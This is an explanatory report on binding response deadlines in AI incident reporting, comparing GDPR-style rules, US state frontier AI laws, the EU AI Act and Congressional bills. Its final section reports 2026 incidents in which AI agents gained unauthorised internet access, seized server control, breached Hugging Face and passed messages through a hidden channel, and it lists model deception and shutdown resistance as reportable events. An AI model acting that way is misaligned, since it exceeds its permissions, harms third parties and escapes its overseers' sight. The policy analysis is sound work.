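# Binding response deadlines as a tool of AI governance

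## What a response deadline requires and when its clock starts

A response deadline requires a named party to report, fix, remove, hand over or answer something within a fixed time after a defined event. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. Other deadlines apply to banks under cyberattack, software makers with a flaw to repair, platforms that host illegal content and states that need evidence from one another. AI laws now set deadlines too, mostly for AI companies to report serious incidents to a public authority.

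A response deadline takes effect only after something has gone wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point about incident reporting in general, which does not prevent hazards but can limit further harm, expose weaknesses in existing controls and inform corrective action. How much harm a deadline can prevent therefore depends on how much is still to come when it expires. With AI that may be very little, since an automated system can do damage in minutes and the people responsible may need days to notice.

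### The parts of a deadline

A complete response deadline has eight parts: the bound party, the triggering event, the clock start, the length, the recipient, the required content, the exceptions and the penalty. A US rule for banks illustrates most of them. It is among the examples in *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023) by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The rule requires a banking organisation to notify its main federal regulator of a serious computer-security incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that one has occurred. The bank is the bound party and the regulator is the recipient. The triggering event is an incident that meets the rule's criteria, and the clock starts when the bank determines that the incident meets them,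 which may be long after the attackers got in.

The required response can range from a phone call to a full technical analysis. The Financial Stability Board suggests that a first report include the time of detection, possible causes, the immediate impact, the first steps towards managing the incident and a contact's name. Exceptions narrow the duty; for instance, Hong Kong's banking regulator gives banks examples of incidents they generally need not report. The penalty for noncompliance may be a fine, an order to correct something or the loss of a legal protection.

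Many AI rules lack some part of what a binding deadline requires. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveys jurisdictions including the EU, the UK, Japan and India, but not the United States or China. It divides a duty to report serious AI incidents into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, how long the reporter has, and what happens if the deadline is missed. It found 27 provisions that impose or recommend such a duty, but only three state both a period and a consequence for missing it. Two are in EU law, and the third gives Brazil's judiciary 72 hours to report adverse events involving generative AI. South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector are more typical. They name a supervisor and a trigger and call for an immediate report, but they are voluntary and set no consequence for a company that fails to report.

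### Reporting, fixing, removing, handing over and answering

How hard a deadline is to meet depends partly on what it requires. A company can nearly always file a report on time, even if the report contains little, but nobody can guarantee that engineers will find a safe repair in 90 days. Deleting a post takes seconds, but somebody first has to decide whether it is illegal, and a short deadline makes it tempting to delete whatever looks doubtful. A company that must hand over electronic evidence has to find the right records and check that it may lawfully release them. A duty to answer is easier to meet, because a ministry with 30 days to respond to a foreign request may simply refuse it.

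The duties also differ in how easily outsiders can check when the clock started. A demand for evidence or a removal order arrives on a date that both sides can prove. But a reporting clock usually starts when the bound party learns or comes to believe something, and outsiders can rarely tell when that happened without seeing the party's internal records.

The same rules can set a deadline for one duty and none for another. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries shorten the time allowed for taking content down. They also require intermediaries to report certain offences to the authorities, but set no deadline for doing so. An intermediary that fails to act loses its safe harbour, the protection from liability for what its users post.

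### Fixed numbers and open standards

Lawmakers can write a standard such as "without undue delay" instead of a numerical limit. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law gets its content before or after people act. In its example, a rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous" substances and leaves an adjudicator to decide afterwards which substances count. A company subject to a 72-hour limit knows in advance that a report after five days is late, but under "without undue delay" it may learn this only when a regulator or court says so.

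*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argued that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for adjudicators to apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires. This favours a deadline with a fixed number of hours or days over one that says "without undue delay". Checking whether a company met a fixed deadline takes two timestamps, and the company can prepare by drafting the form and putting someone on call at weekends. Few people have time during an incident to ask a lawyer what "undue" means.

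The drawback of a fixed deadline is that one number has to fit every case. Three days is very long if an attack is spreading from company to company and very short if investigators must reconstruct months of activity. A firm can also treat the deadline as a target and hold a report it finished on the first day until the third. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 book chapter on regulating frontier AI (the most capable models), warns more generally that specific rules, though easier to enforce, can date quickly and encourage box-ticking, where firms comply in form without changing what they do about the harm. It recommends that policymakers begin mainly with high-level principles but allows that some requirements could already be rules. A reporting deadline seems a good candidate for that exception, since lateness is easier to define in advance than safety.

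The difference between a fixed deadline and a standard such as "without undue delay" is also a matter of degree. If a regulator announces that it will treat any delay beyond three days as undue, the standard becomes nearly the same as a three-day deadline. Legislators can also combine the two forms, as the US bank rule does with "as soon as possible" and a 36-hour limit. The EU's AI Act uses them in separate articles. Article 73 sets fixed periods for reporting serious incidents, while Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay".

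A rule can also distinguish between cases. The periods in Article 73 depend on the harm: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Finer distinctions have a drawback, though, when companies report on themselves. Kaplow observed that some will study them only to work out how best to report their conduct, without behaving any better.

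### Staged reporting

A regulator may want to hear of an incident within hours, when the company involved often knows little about it. The usual compromise is staged reporting, with a separate deadline for each report. The Financial Stability Board recommends this approach for cyber incidents. The first report is an early warning with only minimal information, later ones add the technical details and the latest known impact, and the final report covers the root cause and the measures to prevent a repeat.

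It is still unclear how much a first-stage report of an AI incident should contain. The European Commission's template for serious incidents has fields for what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to the final report. Sidhu and colleagues point out that open-ended questions like these may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

Reporting in stages also adds work while a company is still handling the incident, especially for a company that answers to many authorities. The Financial Stability Board worked through the example of a large international bank with operations in Europe and the United States. In the first 72 hours of a serious cyber incident, the bank would have to call at least five authorities, write 7 to 13 reports, complete 12 to 14 initial forms and enter details into 5 to 9 online portals. The small incident response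 team would have to check each report for accuracy while trying to stop the attack.

### The four intervals

The time between an event and its remedy can be divided into four intervals: from occurrence to detection, when someone notices that something is wrong; from detection to recognition that the event is reportable; from recognition to report; and from report to action. Reporting clocks usually start at recognition, which corresponds to what many laws call awareness, the point at which the party knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has happened.

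A response deadline may cover only a small part of the time between an incident's start and its report. Suppose the law requires a company to report an incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The company's AI system begins leaking customers' medical details on day 0, and an engineer notices odd outputs on day 60. The company's lawyers conclude on day 65 that the event is reportable, and the company files its report on day 68.

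| Interval | Days in the invented example | Length | Does the 72-hour rule limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to detection | 0 to 60 | 60 days | No |
| Detection to recognition | 60 to 65 | 5 days | No |
| Recognition to report | 65 to 68 | 3 days | Yes |
| Report to action | From day 68 | Open | No |

The company has complied fully, and the deadline applied to 3 of the 68 days, or about 4 per cent. If legislators cut the limit to 24 hours, the report would arrive on day 66. If the limit stayed the same but better monitoring halved the time the company took to detect the leak, the report would arrive on day 38.

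Changing when the clock starts can affect the due date more than shortening the limit. In the example, the report would be due on day 63 under a limit of 72 hours from detection, but in the middle of day 66 under a limit of 36 hours from recognition, although that limit is half as long. The Financial Stability Board therefore suggests that authorities allow more time where the clock starts at occurrence or detection, because the company still has to work out what happened, and less where it starts only once the company has judged the incident serious.

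A clock that starts at recognition also gives the bound party some control over its own deadline, because a slow internal assessment postpones it. Several financial authorities have responded by informally telling firms to report incidents that might turn out to be serious. This risks over-reporting, in which firms file so many trivial or doubtful cases that the important ones become harder to find. If the event never meets the legal definition, no clock starts. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes, for example, that California officials said the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's reporting threshold.

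For AI, detection may well be the longest interval. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents. Harm spread thinly over many users may never show up in a provider's own data. In a real case close to the invented one, a model under test at Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the company detected it in late September and the police learned of it in early October.

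Regulators will struggle to measure these intervals unless companies record the right dates. The Commission's template has separate dates for when an incident started, when it ended and when it was detected. From these and the filing date, a regulator could work out how long the company took to detect the incident and then to report it, but not when the company recognised that it had to report. The template also does not define the end date, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, so one company could enter the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped.

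### Three tests of success

Checking whether the bound party met the deadline is the easiest test to apply and the least informative. The company in the example would pass, and it would also have passed if its lawyers had taken until day 90 to recognise the event, as long as it reported by day 93.

A harder test is whether the recipient used what it received, for instance to open an investigation, warn other companies or order a change. A prompt report doesn't help if the regulator never reads it. Financial authorities can use early reports to judge whether an attack could spread to other institutions and to decide whether to make a public statement.

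A deadline should ultimately be judged by whether it reduced harm, which requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Such evidence is scarce. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because they deterred companies from unsafe practices. If so, the benefit came from the prospect of having to report, and harm could have fallen even where officials did little with the reports. However, the figure measures the effect of the whole reporting duty and does not show how much the time limit contributed.

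### The deadline among other design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared reporting systems on seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to causing harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what the recipient does afterwards. The length of the deadline is not one of these dimensions, and timing comes up mainly when they suggest that a phased mandate, with a quick first report and later amendments, may suit severe AI incidents.

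Some of their cases suggest that these other choices can matter a great deal. Certain state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. A tighter deadline would not have led companies to report those breaches, because they treated them as exempt.

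Who receives the reports can matter as much. The voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The US railroad regulator set up a similar scheme, also under NASA, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim expect that AI developers may also be hard to recruit, because they compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models.

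## AI incident reporting deadlines in US states, the EU and Congress

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report certain incidents to state officials. The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties, one for general-purpose models and one for high-risk systems. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress introduced three bills with reporting duties. Most of these deadlines fall between 24 hours and 15 days. The events that trigger a report vary more than the deadlines. The state laws mostly require a report only after someone has died or been injured, while one bill in Congress would cover a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused.

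### The three state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

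The law requires only four items in an ordinary report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but it does not have to do so or file a final report.

The list also omits the date of discovery, from which the 15 days run, so an official cannot tell from the four items alone whether a report is on time. For example, a report filed on 20 March about an incident of 1 February is on time if the company discovered the incident on 10 March, but 23 days late if it discovered it on 10 February.

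New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened a reporting portal in November 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The four required items and the 24-hour rule are the same as in California, but the ordinary deadline is 72 hours.

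New York also defines the start of the 72 hours differently. They run from "a determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The RAISE Act doesn't specify which applies when a company has the facts on Monday and makes its determination on Thursday. If only the determination counted, a slow assessment would postpone the deadline, as under the US bank rule.

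Illinois avoids this problem by starting its 72-hour reporting period from a developer's reasonable belief alone (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The governor signed the law, Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

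The Illinois wording could shorten the delay between detecting an incident and recognizing that it is reportable. In the hypothetical leak from the previous section, an engineer noticed odd outputs on day 60, and the lawyers decided on day 65 that the event was reportable. If the company already had sufficient facts on day 61, the report would be due on day 64 under the Illinois wording, before the lawyers had decided.

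Every frontier developer must report incidents, but under these provisions only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In New York, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state Senate passed it, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

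### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states define a critical safety incident through the same four categories, which concern model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control and deception.

Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The category covers unauthorised access to the weights, changes to them and their exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's systems). Each counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If thieves copied a model's weights and a buyer used them a year later to make a poison, the theft would become reportable only once the poison had hurt someone, by which time a report could not get the weights back.

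The catastrophic harm category covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The RAISE Act defines such a risk by its scale and its cause. The scale is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property losses above $1 billion. The cause must be a frontier model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
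- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Even at that scale, the definition excludes some harms, including harm from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois has virtually the same definition as California and New York. On the natural reading, an AI agent that destroyed $900 million of business records without hurting anyone would fall outside this category. A regulator might argue that any harm counts once such a risk has begun to materialise, since the category's wording is only "harm", but the developer would have a strong reply.

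Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The laws do not define the term, so when someone is killed or injured, a company must decide for itself whether it covers, for example, an agent that kept running for ten minutes after an operator tried to stop it.

Deception is the only category that requires no harm, but it has several conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so deceiving a customer does not qualify. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, though unexpected deception in a test of something else, such as coding skill, could qualify. It must also do so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer therefore has to judge whether the behaviour makes a very rare disaster more likely,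 and honest engineers could easily disagree about that.

The definition also limits the 24-hour rule, which applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If a developer learns that criminals have stolen its weights and plan to use them in an attack tomorrow, neither the 24-hour deadline nor the ordinary one applies under these laws, because the theft has not yet injured anyone. The developer may still have duties under other laws. The injury requirement also helps explain how California officials could place the Hugging Face breach below the reporting threshold.

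This fits poorly with the purpose New York's legislators gave for the duty. According to the findings at the start of the RAISE Act, timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks" and help the government monitor advanced capabilities as they emerge. An emerging risk has usually not hurt anyone yet. The state laws also require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which could cover such risks. But these summaries are due only every three months by default, and they need not mention a theft by outsiders.

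### The EU's two duties

The AI Act uses the term serious incident. It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

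This definition is much wider than the states'. A hiring system that unlawfully rejects older applicants could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone, and the link between the system and the harm can be indirect. The definition still requires harm or a breach of rights, so it does not cover near misses, which are events that could easily have caused harm but did not.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The numbers come from the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, list its periods for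 a first report:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Code's five-day period applies even when stolen weights have not hurt anyone, a case the state laws leave out. A company has less time to report a power failure than a death, possibly because a disruption of infrastructure may still be spreading, so officials can do more with an early report.

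The Code also requires the company to send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and the corrective measures. If a company learned on 1 March that its model had contributed to a death, its first report would be due by 11 March and its first update by about 8 April. If it resolved the incident on 30 April, the final report would be due by 29 June. In a US state, the same company would only have to file a short first report.

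OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act, as Kodama and Chen explain. For signatories, the Code turns an open standard into something close to a fixed rule. A company that has not signed must be ready to argue that any delay was not "undue". The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

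Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, no later than the 2-, 10- or 15-day deadline described in the previous section. In the ordinary 15-day case, it must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, without waiting for the deadline. It may file an incomplete report and complete it later. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could interfere with later analysis of the causes.

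No provider has yet had to meet these limits. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, deferred the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Reporting under Article 73 in effect starts on the same dates, because no system legally counts as high-risk until then.

### The bills in Congress

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has the widest trigger of these rules. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House in late June 2026. A developer would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within 7 days of the date it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The Secretary would have to require faster reports where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill does not specify a deadline for them.

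Reportable activity under the bill includes a model's attempts to deceive operators, resist shutdown or get around safeguards, whether or not anyone is hurt. Attempted theft of model weights also counts if it had a credible chance of success. So do certain capabilities, such as one that could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research without prompting.

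Near misses also count if the developer's own safeguards played no part in preventing the harm. For example, a model might give a user working instructions for a dangerous weapon, with no attack following only because the user was a curious student. The developer would have to report this if the harm was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. If the developer's filter had blocked the instructions, the near-miss clause would not apply.

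The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require the report to state when the developer discovered the relevant information. An official could compare that date with the filing date to check whether the developer had met the deadline, if the developer reported the discovery date honestly. Before the requirements took effect, the Secretary would have up to 180 days to decide which models and developers the bill covers.

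The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives stays closer to the state laws. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026), it grew out of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft allowed 15 days for an incident report, and the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act cut this to 72 hours. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the draft, the same week that lawmakers were reacting to the Hugging Face breach.

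The bill uses the states' four categories but drops the words about death and bodily injury, so unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model would be reportable even if neither resulted. The 72 hours would run from reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, as in Illinois, and the report would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury would also have to be reported to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

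Whether a developer must report an incident depends on the trigger as well as the deadline. In a hypothetical case, a developer confirms on Monday 1 March 2027 that intruders have copied the weights of its best model, and nobody has been hurt. The FRONTIER Act, if it were law, would require a report by Thursday 4 March. The EU's Code would require one by Saturday 6 March, and the AI Incident Reporting Act by Monday 8 March. California, New York and Illinois would not require a report, although New York and Illinois have the same 72-hour period as the FRONTIER Act.

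The FRONTIER Act would also block state reporting laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would block. The bill would raise the standard for incident reports, although federal laws that override state ones often lower it. Companies in California would have 3 days to report instead of 15, and more kinds of incidents would require a report in all three states.

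However, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a reporting system, so if the state duties ended as soon as the bill became law, there might be no working system for ordinary reports in the meantime. The state laws have a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. A state agency can designate a federal rule that is at least as strict, and a developer may then comply with that rule instead. New York would still require a copy of each report.

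The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Representative Ted Lieu in July 2026, is mainly about shutting models down. It would require developers to be able to switch a model off immediately, report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), which gives no deadline for the reports. The bill would also let three federal officials, including the Secretary of Homeland Security, order a developer to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

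None of the three bills has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Academic writers have suggested shorter limits. In *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega proposed that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident that threatens national security. The agency would then help change the developer's safety and security procedures. Ortega modelled the scheme on US rules for civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research.

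The table compares the rules and bills that set out a full reporting duty.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Clock start and length | Recipient | Content | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident, usually with injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for urgent reports | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any internal use | Exempt from public records law | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
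| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California | Exempt from public records law | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | Exempt from public records law | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
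| EU Article 55 with the Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; in the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness | European AI Office | Chain of events, root cause, corrective measures; updates and a final report | Officials must protect confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
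| EU Article 73, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | National market surveillance authority | First report may be incomplete | Officials must protect confidential information | Member states set it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, House bill | Control failures, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner for imminent or ongoing risk | Secretary of Commerce | Description, discovery date, causes, implications; later supplements | Exempt from disclosure; limits on use against the developer | $2 million per day |
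| FRONTIER Act, House bill | Critical safety incident, mostly without any need for harm | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce; law enforcement for urgent reports | Date, reasons it qualifies, any internal use, other details by regulation | Confidential submission | $1 million per violation per day |

The daily penalties in the two bills would make a long delay much more expensive. A report ten days late could cost a developer up to $10 million under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act. In New York, a first violation can cost no more than $1 million, however late the report is.

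### Deadlines for the officials who receive reports

These laws put much less time pressure on the government than on the developer. In all three states the recipient must review each developer report, but the laws set no deadline for reviewing it or deciding on a response. The laws allow officials to pass reports to other parts of government, and New York's office must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. None of the three laws provides for warning other AI companies, which may be running a model with the same weakness.

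The states do have dates for publishing summaries of incidents. California can publish its first annual report, which will combine and anonymise the information, from 1 January 2027. New York's reports begin a year later, and the Illinois General Assembly set 1 January 2029 as the date for that state's first report. Such reports may help legislators improve the law, but they come too late to help anyone deal with a particular incident.

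Of the American proposals, the AI Incident Reporting Act goes furthest in setting deadlines for the recipient of incident reports. When a report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary of Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. A separate 30-day limit refers, apparently by mistake, to the paragraph on supplemental reports, so the Secretary may have no deadline for telling Congress about a first report of a less urgent incident. The 48-hour duty is only to notify, and the people notified cannot themselves order a model offline.

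In the EU, Article 73 requires a market surveillance authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification. The authority has wide discretion over what is appropriate and might only request documents, but it must at least read the report and make a decision in that time.

The FRONTIER Act would set a comparable deadline for private auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, who would have 72 hours to refer any finding of imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. These limits would protect the developer from a prolonged order, but the summary includes no limit on how long the Secretary may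 take to decide.

### Narrow and wide triggers

The first argument for a narrow trigger is the amount of work that reporting requires. A developer that must report every suspicious event has to investigate each one quickly, often with the same engineers who are trying to contain it. This work can grow quickly when several authorities require reports, as the Financial Stability Board's example of a large international bank suggests. AI developers already face overlapping rules, since one death could require reports in three states and the EU, each with its own form and deadline.

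A broad reporting trigger can also overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. The FRONTIER Act sets no severity threshold for unauthorised access to weights, so an employee who opens a file with the wrong permissions might trigger the same report as a foreign intelligence service that copies it. A company facing fines of $1 million a day would have good reason to report both. The state agencies must review every report developers file, so a small office could spend most of its time on permission errors.

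The reports also become harder to keep confidential. A useful near-miss report explains how the safeguards failed, and a report about a dangerous capability may explain how to elicit it. A government database of such reports would be very valuable to thieves. Exemptions from public records laws don't protect against hacking; they only keep people such as journalists and competitors from obtaining the reports by request.

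The strongest reason to define reportable incidents broadly is the purpose of the laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, so that policymakers need neither regulate too early nor wait too long. A definition that usually requires injury will produce few reports. An agency might receive none for several years and be unable to tell whether the models were safe or the threshold was too high. Singer and colleagues say that California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government, and that how to triage this information is one of the early design choices that will shape the system for years.

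A report is also most useful while harm can still be prevented. After a model's weights are stolen, officials can look for the thieves and warn likely targets, and other developers can check whether the same attackers have entered their systems. Once the weights have contributed to a death, it is too late for most of this to help. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours would therefore make little difference if it still started only after harm had occurred.

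The AI Incident Reporting Act limits how reports can be used, to make its broad reporting trigger acceptable to companies. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The Secretary could still use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting duty itself. This protection should make companies more candid, much as limits on punishment have helped NASA's aviation reporting system. But it could also restrict the government's ability to act on what it learns. If a report revealed that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, officials might have to argue in court that an order to improve them was a response to a risk rather than a form of regulation.

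A single trigger need not cover every kind of event. The theft of model weights and the escape of a model each happen at a definite time and remain dangerous after the developer discovers them, so a deadline of a few days makes sense even when nobody has been hurt. A severity test like the "credible prospect" that the AI Incident Reporting Act applies to attempted thefts could exclude permission errors. Deadlines work badly for capabilities, which often emerge gradually over weeks of testing. Two teams may disagree about when a model's help with a cyberattack became "material", so the date from which the deadline runs would be almost arbitrary. The regular risk summaries that the states already require seem a better place to report capabilities, provided that developers must send one early when an assessment changes sharply.

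## How reporting deadlines performed in the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had several times acted on other organisations' systems in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and, separately, used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another. Anthropic's models sent visa forms to the US State Department and a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. No US law clearly required the companies to report any of these events. Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the company recognised what its agents had done, so a deadline that started at recognition would have shortened the delay very little.

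### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the breach to May, when agents in training at OpenAI gained internet access they were not supposed to have. An internal team noticed this late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of the models' hacking skills, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July.

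OpenAI had received three warnings in about six weeks, but no single person had connected them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about a message board that agents had set up among themselves, although another team had seen activity on it in May.

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. According to this summary, the agents went from a first foothold to administrator access across several server clusters in under 13 hours.

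Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had detected the attack earlier that week and informed law enforcement. The company knew that a system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model powered them.

The early and later accounts of how OpenAI discovered its role differ in emphasis. In Willison's summary, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. The technical report describes more steps. On 17 July (16 July in Willison's timeline), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems, but nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging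 Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

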